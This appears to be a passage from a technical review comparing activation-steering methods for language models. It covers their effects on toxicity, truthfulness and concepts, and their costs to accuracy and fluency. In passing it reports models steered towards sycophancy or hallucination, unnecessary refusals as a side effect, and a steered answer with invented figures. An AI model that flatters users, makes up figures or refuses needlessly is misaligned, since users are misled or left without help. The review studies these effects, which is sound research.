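| DeepSeek-7B | 4.30 | 2.23 | 2.30 | 8.49 | 8.67 | 8.38 |

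LinEAS lowered MMLU accuracy by less than one point on every model. Its clearest gain over Linear-AcT was on Gemma, but it also edited twice as many coordinates there, because each method used the type of layer output that worked best for it. On the other three models, the two methods edited the same number of coordinates and differed little or not at all in toxicity. Joint training with LinEAS took 564 seconds, compared with 16 for Linear-AcT.

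Rodríguez and colleagues then gradually raised $\gamma$ on Qwen-7B. With about 1% of the coordinates left (roughly 1,000 of 100,000), toxicity stayed close to its level under the full edit, while perplexity was lower and MMLU accuracy was higher. Training for 100 steps removed little toxicity, and training for 10,000 steps gradually damaged the model, which is unsurprising with 200,000 trainable parameters and only 64 sentences. Comparing the learned 1% with the 1% that have the highest AUROC would show whether learning which coordinates to edit works better than selecting them by score.

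Sparsity makes the maps slightly less effective at inducing a concept. On Gemma2-2B, LinEAS maps for concepts such as "elephant" or "fishing" made the concept appear in 73% of texts without the sparsity penalty and slightly fewer with it, compared with 82% for Linear-AcT. But sparse maps were easier to combine. When Rodríguez and colleagues applied the maps for two concepts one after the other, both concepts appeared in 1.3% of texts with Linear-AcT, 16% with LinEAS without the penalty, and 19% with LinEAS and both parts of the penalty. When they instead asked for both concepts in the prompt, both appeared in 17%.

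The penalty also selected similar layers for different concepts, but the layers changed with the penalty's settings. Some settings concentrated the support around positions 14 to 16, and others around 5, 8 and 9. The learned support is therefore one workable set of coordinates, and others may work equally well.

### FLAS: a learned movement in several steps

LinEAS needs a new set of maps for every concept. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, train a single network that takes a description of the concept in words, including concepts it has never seen. Their method, FLAS, moves a token's activation in $N$ small steps and works out a new direction before each one:

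$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{N}\,v\!\left(h_k, \tfrac{kT}{N}, c\right)$$

The network $v$ computes the direction, or velocity, from the current activation, the time since the movement began, and the description $c$. The total time $T$ acts as the steering strength. By default, $T$ is 2 and FLAS takes three steps, so each step moves the activation by two thirds of the velocity.

Suppose a token starts at (0, 0) and the network returns the velocities (3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 3). The token moves to (2, 0), then (2, 2), then (2, 4). Ordinary steering is the special case in which the velocity never changes, so a fixed vector of (3, 0) at strength 2 would move the token straight to (6, 0).

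The network is about as complex as one extra transformer layer, with 98 million parameters for Gemma-2-2B. It attends to the concept description and can use information from earlier tokens. The intervention applies to every coordinate of every token's activation at one layer, without pooling.

FLAS is a transport method only in a loose sense, because it has no target distribution and doesn't minimize how far activations move. Training adjusts the network so that the language model, with its activations edited, predicts example answers that show the concept. A second loss term penalizes the network for moving activations in the same direction for different concepts.

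### AxBench and the comparison with prompting

Jin and colleagues tested FLAS on AxBench, a benchmark that covers thousands of concepts described in words, such as "numerical references or identifiers". The steered model answers ordinary user requests, and a language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($C$), how well it follows the request ($I$), and fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

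$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and an answer with a zero on any measure gets 0, so mentioning the concept more often can't make up for broken text.

Jin and colleagues report that prompting beat every steering method tested in the original AxBench study. Stronger steering brought out more of the concept but made the answers less fluent and less faithful to the request. The prompts were not trivial, since GPT-4o-mini wrote a separate one for each concept. The table compares the average scores of prompting and several steering methods.

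| Method | Gemma-2-2B, seen concepts | Gemma-2-2B, new concepts | Gemma-2-9B, seen concepts | Gemma-2-9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | none | 0.322 | none |
| Linear-AcT, one layer | 0.144 | none | 0.270 | none |
| Linear-AcT, all layers | 0.187 | none | 0.161 | none |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
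| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

Methods with no score for new concepts need example texts for each concept, whereas HyperSteer uses a large network to turn a description of the concept into a steering vector. HyperSteer narrowly beat prompting on concepts from its training data but did not beat it on new ones.

FLAS beat prompting in all four columns, with the same $T$ for every concept. On new concepts, it led by 0.253 on the 2-billion-parameter model but by only 0.022 on the 9-billion-parameter model. The 95% interval for FLAS's score on the smaller model runs from 0.968 to 1.060. If the uncertainty on the larger model is similar, a lead of 0.022 could easily be chance. Jin and colleagues also took the prompting scores from earlier papers and drew their own sample of new concepts, because AxBench doesn't publish its list. Running both methods on the same concepts would settle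 the comparison.

Linear-AcT's low scores may understate how well it can work. Jin and colleagues fitted it on only 72 examples per side and edited the outputs of whole layers, although Activation Transport had worked best on the outputs of normalisation layers. FLAS's network, by contrast, learned from about 16,000 concepts. It outperformed prompting on new concepts only once the number of training concepts reached somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500.

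AxBench doesn't measure whether the answers are true. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, FLAS steered the model towards numerical references while it explained why city lights hide the stars. The answer included figures that look invented, such as 181,000 artificial lights and $1,200 in damages, but still got full marks for following the request.

FLAS scores higher when it takes several steps. On new concepts with the smaller model, it scored 0.837 with one step, 0.970 with two and 1.015 with three, and going to ten added almost nothing. One step already beat HyperSteer by 0.229, so more than half of FLAS's lead over that method doesn't come from taking additional steps. The extra computation makes generation 52% slower on the smaller model and 39% slower on the larger one.

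FLAS also moves different tokens in quite different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.29. Jin and colleagues conclude that effective steering requires movements that vary from token to token, but the low similarity shows only that their trained network's movements vary. To test whether this variation is necessary, they could train a version that must move all tokens alike, much as a constant vector would test Makarov's clustered map.

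## Effectiveness and side effects compared

A stronger edit usually produces more of the wanted behaviour but also more damage, so a method can look better only because the researchers ran it at a higher strength. A fair comparison therefore has to either tune all methods to the same effect and compare the damage, or allow them the same damage and compare the effects.

The methods should also use the same source texts and get the same amount of tuning, since a method tried at 15 strengths has 15 chances to score well by luck. They should edit the same layers too. If each method uses its own best layers, the result reflects the whole method, including the choice of layers, and is weak evidence about the formula of the edit.

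### Measures of damage

Most papers report perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 14 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 14 equally likely tokens. Perplexity on ordinary text measures how well the steered model predicts fixed sentences, often from Wikipedia, and a rise means the edit has made the model worse at predicting language. Output perplexity measures how well a second, unsteered model predicts the text that the steered model generates, and a rise means the text has become less natural. Output perplexity can miss serious damage, because text that keeps repeating one phrase is easy to predict.

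In MMLU, the model answers each question with a single letter, so the test can't detect damage that builds up over a long response.

Diversity measures detect repetition. Self-BLEU measures the overlap in word sequences between each generated text and the others in its set, so a set of identical texts scores 1. Dist-2 is the share of two-word sequences that are distinct, so a higher score means less repetition.

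Spill-over is the change in a behaviour that nobody meant to change. Raj measures it as

$$T_{i\to j} = B_j^{(i)} - B_j$$

where $B_j$ is the unsteered model's score for behaviour $j$ and $B_j^{(i)}$ is the score while the edit steers behaviour $i$. If steering towards refusal raises the score for sycophancy from 0.50 to 0.56, the spill-over is 0.06.

### Toxicity under a perplexity cap

Rodríguez and colleagues ran their toxicity test five times per setting on Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B, and used both the classifier and Llama3-8B-instruct to judge the continuations. For each method with a strength parameter, they chose the strength that gave the lowest classifier toxicity while raising perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences by less than one point. They also chose the type of layer output that worked best for each method.

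| Model | Method | Edited outputs | Strength | Toxic, classifier (%) | Toxic, judge (%) | Wikipedia perplexity | Output perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | No steering | none | none | 4.17 | 13.4 | 13.98 | 6.68 | 53.1 |
| Gemma2-2B | ActAdd | Feed-forward | 0.5 | 3.96 | 13.4 | 14.69 | 6.67 | 53.0 |
| Gemma2-2B | AURA | Feed-forward | none | 2.12 | 9.0 | 14.18 | 7.04 | 53.0 |
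| Gemma2-2B | ITI | Attention | 8 | 0.74 | 5.4 | 14.90 | 7.44 | 52.6 |
| Gemma2-2B | Mean-AcT | Normalisation | 1 | 0.54 | 4.1 | 14.21 | 7.59 | 51.6 |
| Gemma2-2B | Linear-AcT | Normalisation | 1 | 0.56 | 4.1 | 14.79 | 7.99 | 51.3 |
| Llama3-8B | No steering | none | none | 5.80 | 15.0 | 9.06 | 5.68 | 65.3 |
| Llama3-8B | ActAdd | Attention | 0.3 | 5.57 | 15.7 | 9.71 | 5.85 | 65.5 |
| Llama3-8B | AURA | Feed-forward | none | 1.90 | 8.1 | 9.52 | 6.05 | 65.5 |
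| Llama3-8B | ITI | Attention | 3 | 1.60 | 6.5 | 9.48 | 6.17 | 64.7 |
| Llama3-8B | Mean-AcT | Attention | 1 | 1.38 | 5.6 | 9.56 | 6.36 | 64.7 |
| Llama3-8B | Linear-AcT | Attention | 1 | 1.35 | 6.7 | 9.56 | 6.28 | 64.5 |

Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT were about equally effective on both models. Their classifier scores differed by 0.02 or 0.03 points, while the variation between runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.44. On Gemma, Linear-AcT also did slightly more damage than Mean-AcT on all three measures, so rescaling the coordinates had no visible benefit there.

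The transport methods' lead over ITI is also small. On Gemma, ITI left about 7 toxic continuations in 1,000 and the transport methods left between 5 and 6, a difference within the variation between runs. ITI lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.5 points, compared with 1.5 for Mean-AcT and 1.8 for Linear-AcT. AURA removed less toxicity than any of these three but left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged.

The cap applies only to Wikipedia perplexity. ITI raised Gemma's by 0.92, nearly the full allowance, while Mean-AcT raised it by 0.23. But Mean-AcT did more harm than ITI to MMLU accuracy and output perplexity. A one-point limit on MMLU losses would have ruled out both transport settings in the table for Gemma and kept the ITI setting.

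The full results also allow a comparison on the same outputs. The table below shows classifier toxicity on Gemma, with Wikipedia perplexity in parentheses.

| Edited outputs | ITI | Mean-AcT | Linear-AcT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.74 (14.90) | 1.06 (14.08) | 0.90 (14.21) |
| Normalisation after each block | 3.08 (14.89) | 0.54 (14.21) | 0.56 (14.79) |
| Feed-forward | 4.50 (13.99) | 1.30 (14.33) | 1.30 (14.89) |

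Changing which output ITI steers affects its results far more than switching between the three methods at their best. ITI works well on attention outputs and fails completely on feed-forward outputs, whereas both transport methods remove at least two thirds of the toxicity in every setting tested. This supports the claim that Activation Transport is less sensitive to the choice of layer, but the choice still matters. On Llama's feed-forward outputs, Mean-AcT lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.6 points and Linear-AcT by 3.4, even at strengths below 1.

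### Truthfulness at equal MMLU accuracy

Rodríguez and colleagues measured truthfulness with the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The main score, MC1, is the share of questions for which the model gives the true answer a higher probability than any of the false ones. They ran the transport methods at strength 1. For ITI, they chose the strength with the best MC1 score among those that kept MMLU accuracy no more than 0.1 points below that of the best transport method. This comes close to comparing the methods at equal loss of MMLU accuracy. The table gives MC1 in percent, with MMLU accuracy in parentheses.

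| Model | Edited outputs | ITI | Mean-AcT | Linear-AcT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, unsteered 21.05 (53.10) | Attention | 23.18 (52.10) | 21.62 (52.83) | 21.71 (52.86) |
| | Feed-forward | 24.53 (51.39) | 21.98 (52.84) | 21.93 (52.73) |
| | Normalisation after each block | 23.16 (51.39) | 21.93 (52.77) | 22.45 (52.43) |
| | All normalisation | 23.94 (51.37) | 25.07 (51.81) | 26.00 (51.47) |
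| Llama3-8B, unsteered 25.46 (65.35) | Attention | 27.42 (65.26) | 26.73 (65.37) | 27.17 (65.33) |
| | Feed-forward | 30.11 (64.71) | 26.17 (65.01) | 26.41 (60.98) |
| | All normalisation | 29.65 (64.71) | 32.88 (64.83) | 33.22 (64.78) |

Linear-AcT scored highest on both models, beating ITI's best setting by 1.5 points on Gemma and 3.1 on Llama at about the same MMLU accuracy. This is the strongest result for Activation Transport in these experiments. ActAdd gained 2.0 points on Gemma and 0.7 on Llama, and AURA, a method designed to suppress toxicity, had almost no effect.

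But the transport methods lead only when they edit all normalisation outputs. Everywhere else, ITI scores higher but usually loses more MMLU accuracy. On Llama's feed-forward outputs, ITI gained 3.9 points more than Mean-AcT and lost only 0.3 more on MMLU, while Linear-AcT damaged the model badly. The advantage therefore comes from combining transport with normalisation layers. On Gemma, editing all normalisation outputs doubles the number of edited coordinates compared with the toxicity experiment.

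Linear-AcT beat Mean-AcT by 0.9 points on Gemma, well beyond the variation between runs (0.2 to 0.3). On Llama, the gap was 0.3 points, which is within that variation.

### Inducing concepts, and diversity

The concept-induction experiment covers seven everyday concepts, such as football and clouds. For each concept and strength, Rodríguez and colleagues had Gemma2-2B write 500 continuations of "Once upon a time" and asked Llama3-8B-instruct whether each text referred to the concept. At its best strength of about 1, Linear-AcT induced the median concept in 87% of texts, with an output perplexity of 8.5. ITI needed a strength of about 5 to get roughly the same results, and Mean-AcT peaked at a strength of about 2.5.

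At their best strengths, ITI and Linear-AcT did equally well, but only ITI needed a search to find its best strength. At a strength of 10, ITI still produced fluent text about football but not about clouds.

The judge checks only whether the concept is present, so it misses some side effects. For example, with Linear-AcT at full strength, the flower story turns into a botanical description of sepals and petals, which is fluent and on topic but no longer a story.

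Steering slightly reduced the diversity of continuations of the toxicity prompts, and Linear-AcT reduced it least. Self-BLEU, which rises as texts become more alike, was 0.130 for unsteered text, 0.134 for Linear-AcT, 0.140 for Mean-AcT and 0.144 for ITI. The standard deviations were 0.002 to 0.003 across four sets of 1,000 texts.

### How much the form of the map explains

Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT use the same source texts, pooling and fitting procedure, so comparing them on the same outputs isolates the effect of rescaling. Rescaling had no measurable effect on toxicity, raised truthfulness on one of two models, and preserved slightly more diversity. It also brought the best strength for inducing concepts close to 1.

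Mean-AcT and ITI both add a constant to each coordinate, so the form of the map can't explain why their results differ. The methods also differ in direction, pooling, fitting order and, when the aim is to suppress something, the observed range. The direction may matter most, because the version of ITI in these experiments uses the weights of a linear probe, which Li's group had found to steer much worse than the difference of means. Rodríguez and colleagues used Mean-AcT to represent all difference-of-means methods, so they did not test the stronger, difference-of-means version of ITI.

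Pooling could also explain the gap in MMLU accuracy between ITI and the transport methods. In the AcT paper's ablation, switching Linear-AcT from mean to last-token pooling lowered MMLU accuracy by 3.4 points, which is more than that gap in any of the main results.

The number of edited layers also affects the outcome when the map stays the same. When Jin and colleagues fitted Linear-AcT at every layer instead of one, its AxBench score rose on the smaller Gemma model and fell on the larger one. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that a fully tuned version of its method, which adds one vector at a single layer, beat Linear-AcT in all 12 settings, though Linear-AcT, editing multiple layers, came close in several. This suggests that a well-chosen direction at one layer can work as well as a more flexible map at many. Makarov's finding that CHaRS with its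 released settings was equivalent to Mean-AcT also suggests that the form of the map matters less than its presentation implies.

### A rerun with different tuning

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, reran the older methods as baselines for their own, A-LQR. At every layer, A-LQR measures how far the last token's activation lies along the difference of means and corrects any gap from a target. It calculates the corrections from a linear approximation of how later layers will respond. The researchers tuned all methods for low toxicity and varied text, and held out MMLU accuracy as a check.

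| Method | Gemma-2-2B, toxic (%) | MMLU (%) | Llama-3-8B, toxic (%) | MMLU (%) | Qwen-2.5-14B, toxic (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.16 | 54.5 | 5.14 | 66.0 | 3.26 | 79.4 |
| ActAdd | 1.10 | 35.8 | 0.56 | 47.8 | 0.16 | 61.2 |
| ITI | 0.96 | 50.1 | 0.64 | 62.1 | 0.96 | 76.1 |
| Mean-AcT | 0.50 | 54.6 | 0.72 | 66.1 | 3.64 | 78.5 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.92 | 54.4 | 1.04 | 67.0 | 0.78 | 79.0 |
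| A-LQR | 0.18 | 53.6 | 0.12 | 67.1 | 0.12 | 78.5 |

ActAdd's effectiveness depends heavily on how much damage to the model is allowed. Under the perplexity cap, it had almost no effect on toxicity. In this comparison, it removed 95% of the toxicity on Qwen but lowered MMLU accuracy by about 18 points on every model.

The ranking of ITI and the transport methods on Gemma also reversed. ITI lost less MMLU accuracy in the original experiments, but here it lost 4.4 points while the transport methods lost almost nothing. Both results depend on the steering strengths the researchers chose, so neither ranking holds in general.

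The transport methods were also less reliable across models than the original paper suggests. Mean-AcT made Qwen-2.5-14B slightly more toxic and raised its output perplexity from 8.3 to 10.0. Linear-AcT worked on that model but lowered toxicity only from 3.72% to 3.14% on the 32-billion-parameter version, where ITI reached 1.62%. Skifstad and colleagues were testing competitors to their own method and may not have found the best settings for them. A-LQR raised Gemma's output perplexity from 9.0 to 12.3, more than any other method did.

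Their truthfulness results need more caution. For Linear-AcT, the scores and error margins on Gemma and Llama are identical to two decimals, probably because of a copying error. Mean-AcT raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by only 1.5 points on Gemma and 0.8 on Llama. Its gains on multiple-choice questions in the original experiments were 4.0 and 7.4 points, so it may be easier to steer a model to choose a true answer from a list than to write one.

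### How far CAA can go within a damage budget

Raj developed a procedure for comparing edits at equal damage, which he calls a behaviour–capability frontier. After choosing a layer for CAA, he looked for the strength that had the largest effect while reducing accuracy by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The limit applied separately to MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). An edit counted as safe only if even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was within the limit on all three. Raj then tested the edit on new questions without changing it further.

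With four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions, there were 56 cases.

| Budget (points) | Cases with a usable edit | Edits that passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

To pass, an edit had to have a clear effect and keep losses within the budget. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 edits still had their effect on new questions but only 9 stayed within the budget, so excessive losses were the main reason edits failed.

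The 1-point result partly reflects sampling error. Suppose an edit changes 6% of 1,500 answers, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. Accuracy stays the same, but the standard error is about 0.63 points, so the lower end of the interval is more than a point below zero and the edit fails. Raj also notes that the tightest budget may reject edits that do no real harm.

Steering that stayed within the budget on three benchmarks still reduced performance on other tests. At the 3-point budget, accuracy on the GSM8K maths word problems fell by 10.2 points on average, and perplexity on Wikipedia articles from WikiText-2 rose by 6.6%. The GSM8K test had only 64 questions, so the fall was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. The three benchmarks in the budget compare the probabilities of given answers, whereas GSM8K requires a written solution, in which small errors can accumulate.

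The effect did not always carry over to free text either. A judge scored responses to 24 prompts per behaviour from 0 to 4.

| Behaviour | Steered against it | No steering | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Steering against hallucination increased it as much as steering towards it did. Raj excluded 12 of the 288 sets of responses, all from Llama 3.1, because at least one response in each never ended. Endless text is a sign of damage, so the scores understate the harm.

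### Stress tests at one fixed strength

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, tested whether steering still works when the prompt changes but the settings don't. They compared CAA, ITI and two methods based on principal components on eight sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as refusal and hallucination. Each method ran at one fixed strength per model and had to pass three tests:

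- **Control:** the wanted answer must have a probability of at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 more than without steering. Accuracy must rise by 0.05, and the results must be stable across questions.
- **Utility:** accuracy on four general benchmarks may fall by at most 2 points.
- **Robustness:** under the worst change to the prompt, the wanted answer must keep at least 80% of its probability.

The changes included different answer labels, a preamble that gives the model a role, and questions written in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. The table gives the probability of the wanted answer on the refusal questions.

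| Model | No steering | CAA | CAA, Base64 | ITI | ITI, Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.46 |

On these questions, all eight combinations failed the control test. CAA passed the utility test on every model, and ITI passed it on none. Only CAA on Gemma-7B passed the robustness test.

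Ding and colleagues conclude that steering is brittle, but the Base64 results are weak evidence for this. Each question has two possible answers, and every encoded score is close to 0.5, as it would be if the models couldn't read the questions. With an encoded score of 0.5, any method that scores above 0.625 on ordinary questions fails the robustness test. CAA on Gemma-7B passed because its ordinary score was only 0.58. The role preambles and new labels changed the refusal scores by between −0.05 and +0.13, which is much less alarming.

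The control test is also hard to pass when the starting score is high. Llama-2-7B-Chat needed to reach 0.80 to pass, so CAA's score of 0.77 counts as a failure.

The utility results are more informative because they compare CAA and ITI at equal effect: both raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusal probability to 0.77 by adding a vector to the residual stream at the same layer. CAA raised average accuracy on the general benchmarks by 1.5 points, while ITI lowered it by 11.3. This version of ITI selects no attention heads and again uses a probe's weights as its direction, so the result adds to the evidence that the difference of means is the better direction. However, ITI's strength of 20 was the best over all eight sets of questions, and a lower strength might have given the same refusal score with a smaller loss of accuracy.

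### Effects on other behaviours

Benchmarks of knowledge and fluency don't measure whether an edit that reduces toxicity also makes a model more biased or more likely to refuse. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured spill-over between 67 behaviours in three models and found it widespread and often asymmetric. For example, steering behaviour A could strengthen B while steering B weakened A. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the spill-over, which is consistent with the weak correlations that Raj found.

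Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma-2 chat models. They measured fluency, general ability, social bias, truthfulness, resistance to jailbreaks, and unnecessary refusals. They scaled eleven kinds of damage to a common range, averaged them, and plotted the average against how clearly the output expressed the target concept. No activation-steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage. The average weights all eleven kinds equally, so a user who cares mostly about one might rank the methods differently.

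On the smaller model, a prompt written by a language model raised the concept score by 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 2. On the same scale, it lowered relevance to the user's request by 0.11 and fluency by 0.01. The difference of means raised the concept score by only 0.31 and lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26. With prompts in four other languages, it still raised the concept score by 0.31, but the drops in relevance and fluency more than doubled. FLAS raised the concept score by 1.06 in English and by 0.47 in the other languages.

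Weak steering sometimes improved measures it was not meant to affect. Steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed these gains, so they came from the specific direction and not just from disturbing the activations.

Yang and colleagues did not include Mean-AcT or Linear-AcT. Skifstad and colleagues included both, but their side-effect measures cover only general knowledge and text quality. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* also uses Linear-AcT as a baseline and lists MMLU and GSM8K among its measures. It is therefore still unclear how transport maps affect bias or refusals. The results for the difference of means are weak evidence on this question, because that method edited a single layer and had no range limit.

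### Effects and costs by method

The table lists the main measurements. The CAA figures come from chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and all others come from 2-billion-parameter Gemma models. Tuning and metrics differ between research groups, so only rows from the same group are directly comparable.

| Method | Support | Pooling | Effect | Measured cost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
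| ActAdd | Feed-forward outputs | None; one pair of prompts | Toxic outputs from 4.2% to 4.0% | MMLU −0.1 points; Wikipedia perplexity +0.7 | Rodríguez and colleagues |
| AURA | Feed-forward coordinates with AUROC above 0.5 | Maximum | Toxic outputs from 4.2% to 2.1% | MMLU −0.1; Wikipedia perplexity +0.2 | Rodríguez and colleagues |
| ITI | Attention outputs | Last token | Toxic outputs from 4.2% to 0.7% | MMLU −0.5; Wikipedia perplexity +0.9 | Rodríguez and colleagues |
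| Mean-AcT | Normalisation outputs, within the observed range | Mean | Toxic outputs from 4.2% to 0.5% | MMLU −1.5; Wikipedia perplexity +0.2 | Rodríguez and colleagues |
| Linear-AcT | Normalisation outputs, within the observed range | Mean | Toxic outputs from 4.2% to 0.6% | MMLU −1.8; Wikipedia perplexity +0.8 | Rodríguez and colleagues |
| Linear-AcT | All normalisation outputs | Mean | TruthfulQA MC1 from 21.1% to 26.0% | MMLU −1.6 | Rodríguez and colleagues |
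| CHaRS | All coordinates of the edited layers | Mean | Toxic outputs from 2.9% to 0.5% | MMLU −2.3; Wikipedia perplexity +0.7 | Abdullaev and colleagues |
| A-LQR | Last token at every layer | Last token | Toxic outputs from 4.2% to 0.2% | MMLU −1.0; output perplexity +3.3 | Skifstad and colleagues |
| CAA | Residual stream at one layer | Answer letter | Probability of the wanted answer +0.12 on average | GSM8K −10.2 points; WikiText-2 perplexity +6.6% | Raj |
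| CAA | Residual stream at one layer | Answer letter | Refusal probability from 0.65 to 0.77 | Four general benchmarks +1.5 points on average | Ding and colleagues |
| FLAS | All tokens at one layer | None | Concept score +1.06 out of 2 | Relevance −0.67; fluency −0.15 | Yang and colleagues |
| Prompting | None | None | Concept score +0.96 out of 2 | Relevance −0.11; fluency −0.01 | Yang and colleagues |
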